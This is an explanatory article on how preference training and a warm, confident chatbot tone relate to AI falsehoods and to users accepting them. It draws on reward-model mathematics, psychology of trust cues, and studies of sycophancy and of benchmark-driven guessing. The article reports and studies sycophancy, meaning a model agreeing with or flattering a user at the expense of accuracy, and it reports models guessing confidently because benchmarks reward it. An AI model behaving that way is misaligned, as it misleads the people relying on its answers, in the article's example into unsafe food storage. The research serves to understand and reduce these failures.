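# Agreeable tone in preference-trained chatbots and why users accept false answers

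## Preference training, tone and the acceptance of false statements

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude usually answer in a friendly, assured tone. Part of that tone comes from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people, or a model of people's choices, rate higher. Chat models also state falsehoods, and some users believe them. Whether the tone is connected to these false beliefs involves two questions, which could have different answers. The first is whether training for approval or warmth makes a model state more falsehoods. The second is whether a friendly, confident or agreeing manner makes a person more likely to believe a falsehood once the model has stated it.

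Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long home-made garlic oil keeps on the kitchen counter. The chatbot might reply "A month" or "What a lovely thing to make! Don't worry at all, it will definitely keep for a month." Both replies contain the same false claim. The bacterium that causes botulism can grow in raw garlic stored under oil at room temperature, so the oil should be kept in the fridge, and only for days.

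The replies differ in tone, the manner of an answer as distinct from its factual content. The compliment and the reassurance add warmth, language that leads the reader to infer friendly intent. "Definitely" raises the expressed confidence, which is how certain the wording sounds, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. Warmth and confidence can vary independently. For example, "A month" is cold but unhedged, and "I'd love to help, though I'm honestly not sure" is warm but uncertain. Fluency, the ease with which the text reads, is high in both replies; scrambling the word order would lower it without changing the claim. An experiment that compared only these two replies would change warmth, confidence and length together, so it could not show which of them influenced the reader.

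Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, so it depends on content rather than tone. Suppose the user had written "I'm fairly sure it keeps for a month, right?" and the same model, asked neutrally, would have recommended the fridge. A curt "Right" would then be sycophantic even though it isn't warm. The model could also be warm without being sycophantic, for example by replying "What a lovely idea, but please keep it in the fridge."

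Acceptance means the user treats the statement as true, as shown by belief, choice or action. A user who leaves the jar on the counter has accepted the statement. Giving the chatbot five stars for friendliness does not count as acceptance if the user then puts the jar in the fridge.

### How a chat model gets its manner

Developers train a chat model in stages, and nearly all of them can affect its tone. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a large neural network on a vast body of text until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not consistently answer questions, and it may follow a question with more questions of the same kind.

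Chatbots pick up an agreeable tone during supervised fine-tuning. People write example answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. If the writers tend to open with a compliment, the model will too.

Next the developer collects comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and a human rater marks which is better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers to a prompt and gives higher scores to the kind that raters chose. In the last stage, the chat model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with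 human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with prompts that users had submitted to earlier versions of the model. Labelers found InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's, and the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably.

The comparison is the weak point because it records which reply a rater chose but not why. A rater who prefers the second garlic reply may have enjoyed its warmth, taken "definitely" as a sign of knowledge, or simply not known about botulism. The reward model learns to predict raters' preferences from thousands of such choices, so any feature that regularly occurs in chosen replies can raise the score, whether or not it has to do with truth.

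Later methods change who judges the answers or how the judgements are used in training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, often using a list of written principles. Some developers also write a specification of the model's intended behaviour and character, which they use to produce training examples or grade answers.

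Unlike a bare preference, a written specification lets developers require friendliness and accuracy separately and state which takes priority. But all of these methods still depend on a human or automated judge, which cannot penalize a falsehood it does not notice. Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove this problem, since the model may have learned its preferences from human raters.

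To establish that preference training causes sycophancy, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without that training, or trained on different preferences. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, a guide for working scientists, says that fine-tuning of this type "induces sycophancy". A description of the training procedure does not establish that causal claim.

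### Why models state falsehoods at all

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a model. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes two kinds. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts, as the garlic reply does. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or from material the user supplied, as when a chatbot summarizes a recipe and reverses its storage advice.

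Some of these errors predate preference training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation begins with pretraining, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. Spelling has patterns a model can learn, but birthdays have none, and a date that the text mentions once or never looks much like any other date. They prove, for an idealized case, that if a base model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the base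 model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The result covers base models only. A finished chat model can still answer "I don't know", and one that always did so would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues attribute finished models' continued guessing to the way the field grades them. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a one-in-ten chance, for example, a guess earns an average of a tenth of a point. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

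A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outscores GPT-5-mini on accuracy, by 24% to 22% according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and answered 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% and answered 26% wrongly. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy therefore ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboard rank has a reason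 not to adopt it.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A model can adjust to this rule as a student would.

The guessing argument is sound, almost trivially so. The step from test scores to the behaviour of released models is less certain, because it assumes that developers choose data, algorithms and releases with these scores in view, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. Experiments on the reward itself are consistent with the argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for saying "I don't know", and a moderate reward cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.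 Getting a model to respond to a stated confidence threshold has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt produced no distinct behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes a training method intended to fix this.

A cold model has the same incentive to guess as a warm one, so this argument does not concern warmth or approval. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF, AI feedback and DPO among the techniques that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so citing them as proof that training for approval makes models less truthful is a misreading. They do reprint histograms from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 in which the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. They also contrast base models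 in general with post-trained ones, which may lose that match. But those are internal probabilities over the options A to D and do not measure how sure a sentence sounds.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, training will push the model towards detailed fabrication. The link to preference training therefore depends on whether real raters and reward models do favour those things, which is an empirical question.

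### Two routes from tone to false belief

Shao (2025), in *Beyond Misinformation*, applies to hallucinations a distinction from research on human misinformation between supply (how falsehoods arise) and demand (why audiences believe them). Tone could affect both.

In the training route, training changes what the model says. A model that developers push towards warmth or approval might agree with mistaken users more often, soften corrections until they no longer correct the error, or guess where it would previously have declined to answer. In the manner route, the model's manner changes what the user believes. The garlic claim is false in any tone, but more people may leave the jar out if the model sounds kind and certain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that confident phrasing, fluency, displays of empathy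 and sycophancy can all lead users to mistake polish for reliability, and that models write fabricated passages in the same prose as true ones.

The effects of more false statements and a higher acceptance rate multiply. If a chatbot makes 10 false statements in 100 answers and users accept 40% of those statements, they form four false beliefs. If training doubles the number of false statements or a warmer manner doubles the acceptance rate, they form eight, and if both happen, they form sixteen. The two effects can also offset each other. Preference training that makes a model both more accurate and more persuasive could leave users with fewer false beliefs overall, even though they would be more likely to accept each remaining error.

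Researchers can test the training route without human readers by counting the errors of two versions of a model that differ in the training at issue. To test the manner route, they can write replies by hand that make the same claim in different tones, then measure what people believe. Sycophancy is harder to study because it involves both routes. The training may produce the agreement, and the agreement may then persuade people. An experiment that has people talk with a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one changes both the content and the manner of the replies at once.

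### Counting acceptance

Researchers who study how users respond to chatbots mostly speak of reliance. They use "overreliance" for following a chatbot's answer when it is wrong and "underreliance" for rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. People may rely on a system because they trust it, but also because they want to save time. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and came to the similar view that ratings of trust or confidence do not indicate whether people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

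*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warmth in chatbots for information search, notes that underreliance gets less research than overreliance and can do as much harm, since some people reject advice from models that are substantially more accurate than humans. An invented example shows why both errors belong in one table. A chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, first in a plain tone and then in a warm one.

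| | Plain tone: accepted | Plain tone: rejected | Warm tone: accepted | Warm tone: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 48 | 32 (underreliance) | 72 | 8 (underreliance) |
| 20 wrong answers | 4 (overreliance) | 16 | 10 (overreliance) | 10 |

The warm tone raises acceptance of wrong answers from 20% to 50% and of right answers from 60% to 90%. Both rise by 30 percentage points, so users are more willing to accept any answer but no worse at telling right from wrong. Their correct verdicts (right answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected) rise from 64 to 82 out of 100, because this chatbot is usually right. With a chatbot that is wrong on 80 questions and right on 20, the same acceptance rates would make correct verdicts drop from 76 to 58. If the warm tone had raised acceptance of wrong answers only, users' judgement would have got worse. An experiment that uses only false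 answers cannot distinguish worse judgement from a greater willingness to accept any answer. It can still show harm, since six more people in the warm condition have a jar of garlic oil on the counter.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants and found that adding an explanation to an answer increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided.

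Another problem with the bottom row of the table is that someone who already believed that garlic oil keeps for a month, and then reads a chatbot saying so, counts as overreliant even though the chatbot may have changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers dealt with this by recording each participant's own answer before showing the chatbot's. They can then count only the cases in which the two answers disagree, and measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right reject bad advice.

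This scheme gives no score to cases in which the user and the chatbot both start out wrong, on the assumption that the overlap is a coincidence. That is sensible for most chatbots, but a sycophantic chatbot's answer depends on what the user already thought, so the scheme discards the evidence that matters most. The chatbot does harm by failing to correct the user, and measuring that harm requires comparing the user's conclusion with what the same user would have concluded after talking to a chatbot that disagreed.

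## Why people take friendliness and confidence as signs of truth

A trust cue is a feature of speech or manner from which people infer that a speaker is honest or competent. Suppose a chatbot tells a user "What a lovely thing to make!" and then gives the wrong storage time for garlic oil kept on the counter. The compliment is not evidence about whether the bacterium that causes botulism grows in the oil. If the compliment still makes the user more likely to leave the jar out, the user has inferred something about the chatbot from it. Honesty and competence are separate, because a speaker can mislead a listener or simply be mistaken. A chatbot that gives the wrong storage time is usually mistaken, but psychologists developed several of the relevant theories for speakers who might mislead.

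### Friendliness as a sign of good intent

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people judge one another on warmth and competence. Warmth is perceived intent, which includes friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Competence is perceived ability, such as intelligence and skill. Warmth in their sense is an impression of a person, whereas a warm tone is a property of wording. Their theory suggests that a warm tone may still lead readers to trust a writer, because people group friendliness with trustworthiness and so take signs of friendliness as signs of trustworthiness. People also judge warmth before competence. After they see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgments of its trustworthiness match those they make with unlimited time more closely than their judgments of its competence do.

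In a classic 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch gave undergraduates a list of an imaginary person's traits, such as intelligent, skillful and determined, and included "warm" for some students and "cold" for others. That one word changed the whole impression, so that the intelligent person seemed wise when described as warm but sly when described as cold. Asch measured only impressions and did not test whether students would act on the person's advice.

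An adviser who has never heard of botulism can mean well and still give the wrong storage time for food. Warmth should therefore raise belief mainly where the listener suspects a motive, for example when a chatbot recommends a product. It could also affect belief in a plain fact through the halo effect, the expectation that a person's good qualities go together. Fiske and colleagues describe the correlation between perceived warmth and competence as modest. It holds for judgements of individuals but often reverses for social groups. In every country studied, people saw older people as nice but not smart, and rich people as smart but not nice. If users come to think of cheerful assistants as a group, warmth could even make a chatbot seem less competent.

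Another reason to expect friendliness to have a small effect is that people know almost anyone can be pleasant when the situation calls for it, so they learn little from pleasant behaviour. They learn much more from mean behaviour because they attribute it to character. If so, adding a compliment to a plain reply should have little effect, while adding an insult should have a large negative one. An experiment that compared only a friendly chatbot with a rude one could then find a large difference caused by the rudeness rather than the friendliness, so it needs a neutral version as well.

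### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Confident wording, such as "definitely", can make a speaker seem more competent. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported that two thirds would rather hire that adviser. The students also thought the overconfident adviser was more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, credited that adviser with more correct judgements. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

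Confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility if the speaker turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed participants two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people presume confidence to be a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about a speaker's calibration. Using that evidence takes some sophistication, since in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children aged five and six did not.

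*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether feedback explains why the two results seem to contradict each other. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then received an estimate, with a stated level of confidence, from an adviser who they knew had seen a full-body picture, and could revise their guess. In the second of two experiments, with 377 participants, some learned for free after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some could give up a lottery ticket to find out, and some could not find out. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two.

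| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For a fee | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

Only the differences in the lower two rows are statistically significant. With no feedback, participants followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally. Confidence also discouraged checking. Of the participants with a confident adviser, 35% paid for feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Most chatbot users are probably closer to the lower two rows, since checking an answer takes effort and is sometimes impossible.

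In the free-feedback group, participants gave confident, inaccurate advisers the lowest credibility scores, averaging 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for unconfident, inaccurate ones. But an adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how closely participants followed the advice.

Not everyone takes confidence as a sign of truth. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. If a chatbot answers a question about garlic with "definitely", such a reader might suspect that the answer doesn't account for how the garlic was prepared.

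### Belief without a reason to doubt

Perhaps most readers would believe the storage advice whatever its tone. Levine (2014) proposed in truth-default theory that people presume others are honest without thinking about it. The possibility of deceit often doesn't come to mind until something triggers suspicion, such as a visible motive to lie. The presumption usually serves people well because most messages are honest. It also explains why people in lie-detection studies recognize truths more often than lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarizes Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 such studies, in which people recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Participants in these studies know that some speakers are lying, and Levine expects the presumption to be stronger in ordinary life, where nobody has raised the question. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance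 Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes an experiment from Levine's student days in which telling people that deception was possible reduced their bias towards belief but did not eliminate it.

Truth-default theory concerns deceit, and Levine defines a message without any deceptive purpose as honest even if it is false, so the garlic reply would count as honest. The theory therefore explains why a user does not suspect a chatbot of lying, but we need a further assumption to explain why the user does not suspect it of being wrong. Some evidence supports a broader tendency to believe information. Pantazi and colleagues cite multiple studies in which participants based their judgements on information that the experimenters had explicitly marked as false.

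Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for filtering misinformation. They reason that people depend on what others tell them, and that communication would not remain worthwhile without such a filter. The filter responds to a speaker's intentions early in life. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested children aged three to five and found that even the three-year-olds preferred the testimony of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. The children did not understand that a known liar's statement was false until about age four.

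Both theories allow for trust and for suspicion, but they differ over what listeners do when nothing seems wrong. Levine holds that listeners have not considered deceit at all, while Sperber holds that some checking is part of normal communication. This difference matters less for chatbots than it first appears, because Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in communication comes from other people's interests and honesty rather than their competence. If a user sees no reason for a chatbot to lie about garlic, the chatbot has passed the more important check. It may still be incompetent, and a friendly manner is weaker evidence of competence than of honesty.

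A third explanation, which doesn't depend on the speaker, is that people may mistake the fluency of a message for a sign that it is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or harder to read against a white background. Participants judged the easier statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance. Colour has no bearing on whether the statements are true, so ease of reading must have influenced the judgments. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has an effect nearly four times as large.

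*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists other sources of ease, including print fonts, clear audio and a familiar accent. Chatbot prose is also easy to read, but applying a result about coloured type to it is an extrapolation. Brashier (2019) describes judgements of truth as drawing on prior probabilities and memory as well as feelings such as fluency, so a reader who remembers a warning about botulism has a reason to doubt a fluent sentence that contradicts it.

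### How the cues carry over to machines

Experiments reviewed in *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) suggest that knowing a chatbot is software does not stop people from responding to its manners. In one, which Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) summarize, people evaluated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it, as they might with a human teacher. Nass and Moon call such behaviour mindless because people apply social rules out of habit, even though they don't think the computer is a person. *The Media Equation*, by Reeves and Nass, goes further and claims that people treat computers, television and new media as real people and places. If that is right, every trust cue described so far should work for a chatbot. But being polite to a computer doesn't mean believing what it says, and the computers in these experiments could not hold a conversation. The habit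 may have weakened since then as people became familiar with computers, or fluent chatbots may have strengthened it.

People also hold beliefs about machines in general. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, introduced the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that attributes machine-like virtues to whatever a machine produces. For example, a reader assumes that a story chosen by a machine "must be objective in its selection" (quoted in Waddell, 2026). Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people make airline reservations and found that participants gave their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the kind of agent made no difference to people who did not hold such beliefs about machines. Researchers now distinguish this positive heuristic, that machines are accurate and precise, from a negative one,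 that they cannot make nuanced or subjective judgements.

These theories lead to different predictions for a chatbot that answers a question about storage time with "A month" for one group of readers and "What a lovely thing to make! A month." for another. If people treat computers as social actors, the compliment should help about as much as it would from a human adviser. Under the positive machine heuristic, it should make readers less likely to accept the answer, because users expect a machine to be precise about facts and chatty wording makes the chatbot seem less like a machine. The effect could be the opposite for a question such as whether to forgive a friend, where the negative heuristic becomes relevant and warmth might make up for what users think machines lack.

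The confidence heuristic implies no difference in how readily readers believe the two replies, since neither is hedged. Fluency implies little or no difference, because the compliment does not make "A month" easier to read. Under truth-default theory, most readers would accept both replies, and the compliment would matter only if it made readers suspicious, for instance because the chatbot belonged to a company that sells preserving jars. Finding no effect on the garlic question would be consistent with all three explanations, so an experiment to distinguish them needs several topics and some readers with a reason to be suspicious.

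### An illustration: what a confident answer is worth

Suppose a human adviser answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The adviser sounds confident in 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. (All the numbers in this illustration are invented.) That makes 56 confident right answers and 9 confident wrong ones, so 56 of the 65 confident answers are right, or about 86%. A listener who knows the adviser's record should start at 70% and go up to 86% on hearing a confident answer. In the notation of probability,

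P(right | confident) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.86.

A chatbot also gets 70 out of 100 answers right, but it sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Its confident answers are therefore right 70% of the time, the same as its answers overall, so its confidence doesn't help a listener tell which answers are right. A listener who trusts the chatbot's confident answers as much as the human adviser's will overestimate the chance that each one is right by about 16 percentage points.

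The error is larger on harder questions. If the chatbot gets only half of the questions right, a listener who judges its confidence as they would a person's will put the chance that a confident answer is right at 73%, which is 23 points too high. If the chatbot gets 95% right, the estimate is only 3 points too high. The listener will also doubt the chatbot's rare hedged answers too much, because these are right 70% of the time, whereas a human adviser's hedged answers are right only 40% of the time.

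The calculation assumes that listeners adjust their belief to the cue. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with its rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people reason in a Bayesian way from the information they have. The calculation fits the rival account better. Under truth-default theory, a listener might believe the chatbot almost completely from the start, and hearing "definitely" would then barely raise that belief.

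A more serious objection is that confidence may track accuracy less closely in real people than in the invented human adviser. Sah and colleagues cite some studies that found only a weak relation between people's confidence and accuracy, and others that found no relation. If the human adviser sounded confident in 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, a confident answer would be right about 76% of the time. A listener who went up to 86% would already be overestimating the human's accuracy by 10 points, and the chatbot would add only another 6 points to that error. The argument that chatbots exploit a sound human habit depends on confidence being clearly more informative in people than in chatbots, and only measurements of both can establish that.

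### Whether users can learn to ignore the cues

A person can easily say "definitely" without knowing the answer. Confidence stays informative between people, to the extent that it does, because listeners punish confident errors afterwards, as the participants did in the witness experiment. Listeners can do this only if they discover the error, remember who made it and later have a chance to hold it against the speaker. A chatbot's errors are spread over many users, who mostly never discuss them with each other. Their lost trust may hurt the developer, but it changes the wording of the next answer only if the developer changes the model.

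Other cues are informative because they are hard to fake. Someone who knows nothing about botulism would struggle to write three smooth paragraphs about it, so a person's fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A language model's fabrications are just as smooth, so fluency perhaps loses the most value as a cue. Warmth takes a person time and attention, while a chatbot can easily add it to every reply. But people already discount human friendliness because it is easy to put on, so warmth loses less value. An honest manner may have had hardly any value as a cue to begin with. Levine traces it to eleven behaviours and impressions that together make a person seem honest, and finds that they have little to do with whether the person is honest.

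People can learn that an adviser's confidence is worthless, as the free-feedback results show, but chatbot users get worse feedback. Most jars of garlic oil left on a counter will not poison anyone, so a user who follows bad advice to store it there will usually conclude that the advice was good. Even accurate feedback takes time to accumulate. In the illustration, a user who applies the human rule expects between one and two errors in ten confident answers, while the chatbot makes three on average. About one in seven users who check ten confident answers will find no more than one error, and so will have no reason to change the rule.

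In experiments by Leong (2017), participants overrated advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions too often despite repeated feedback, apparently because they began optimistic and gave more weight to results that fitted their expectations. The bias disappeared when participants started with realistic expectations, which suggests that telling users a chatbot's error rate at the outset could work better than letting them discover it. Training can also partly change how people respond to fluency. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found the usual link between ease and truth harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

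Users can also overreact to an error. The witness experiment suggests that one confident mistake may leave a speaker less credible than someone who hedged. In the illustration, a user who discovers that the chatbot's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy should go back to giving each answer a 70% chance of being right. A user who instead rejects every confident answer will reject more than two right answers for each wrong one.

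## What raters and reward models prefer

If the word "definitely" makes users think that a chatbot knows the answer, it may do the same to the raters who compare answers for a developer, and their choices help train the next model. How much this affects the model depends on how often raters choose a false answer that sounds friendly or confident, or agrees with the user, over a plainer true one, and on how strongly their choices influence training.

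### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores, and exp(t) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power t. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if it leads by 1 and an 88% chance if it leads by 2. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

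For each prompt, the chat model's training then tries to maximize the average score minus the penalty for drift:

(average of r(x, y)) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where y is an answer the model generates, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model replies to x with y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. β is the strength of the penalty. If training found the exact optimum, the new probabilities would be

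π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. The smaller β is, the more a given lead in score matters. DPO aims at the same optimum.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose a model can answer the garlic question with either a plain true reply or a warm false one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, warmth adds 0.4 to an answer's average fitted score. Accuracy would add 1.0 if raters always noticed the error, but they notice it only 30% of the time, so it adds 0.3. The warm false reply therefore scores 0.1 higher and wins about 52.5% of comparisons.

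With a penalty strength of 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of the false reply by exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.7. If the starting model gave the false reply 20% of the time, the trained model gives it about 40% of the time. Halving the penalty raises that share to 65%, while a penalty of 1 gives 22%. The raters' attention matters even more, because it determines whether training makes the false reply more or less common. If they noticed the error half the time, the true reply would score higher, and the same training would reduce the false reply's share from 20% to about 8%.

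Averaging over raters who notice the error and raters who miss it makes little difference here, since calculating the two groups separately also gives about 52.5%. The result does depend on allowing the model only two replies. Suppose it can also give a warm true reply and a plain false one, and that before training it is wrong 20% of the time and warm half the time, whether right or wrong. The warm true reply then has the highest score, 0.7, and training with the same penalty makes the model warmer while reducing the share of false replies from 20% to about 1%.

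By this calculation, raters' preference for warmth leads to false answers only where the model cannot easily be both warm and correct. A reply can include both a compliment and the correct storage time, but it cannot both agree with a user's false belief and correct it. This gives more reason to expect preference training to increase sycophancy than to increase errors through warmth alone. The calculation also assumes that the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the optimum. Real reward models are trained on a limited number of comparisons and can inaccurately score answers unlike those in their training data.

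Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition under which training increases agreement, using the same formula with β as the inverse of the penalty strength. For prompts that contain a user's false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. When the penalty is strong, training increases agreement if the agreeing answers have the higher average score. When it is weak, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough. The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the false reply. In the two-reply example, a false reply that began with a 1% share would end with less than 3%.

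In their account of where the score gap comes from, raters could choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction, provided they reject a few agreeing answers very consistently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an independent formal analysis from the same year, shares the premise that a reward model can learn raters' bias and training can amplify it, and describes its Bradley-Terry argument as consistent with theirs.

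To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to endorse the mistake in 64 answers and correct it in another 64, then scored all the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so on most prompts the reward favoured correcting the user. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N sampling that imitates the pressure of training. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, so the sorting did not guarantee this result.

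They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, this would matter for ratings that a product collects from its own users, which OpenAI had added as a signal for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### What raters chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) published an early and influential analysis of real comparisons, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The 2023 assistants they tested often deferred to users, and a tentative wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%. To find out whether raters had encouraged this, they sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd-workers' choices. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness,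 friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices, in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs or was truthful. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. An increase of that size, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, more than twice the lead in the garlic example. In the chart of features, "authoritative" and "empathetic" come directly below matching the user's beliefs, "truthful" is fifth, and "friendly" and "polite" are much further down. The exact order depends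 on the modelling choices, but matching the user's beliefs stays among the most predictive features. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so an error that both GPT-4 and the rater missed would count as truth.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The team drew 4,096 sycophantic answers per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the falsehoods were unusually persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. But the bare corrections were only remarks such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", so the result may reflect a preference for explanation more than for agreement. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, though on the hardest misconceptions the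 sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a reply to somebody else, so the sycophantic answer did not flatter them. When they preferred it, it had either convinced them or repeated something they already believed. This failure resembles the unnoticed error in the garlic example and could occur even if raters had no preference for agreement.

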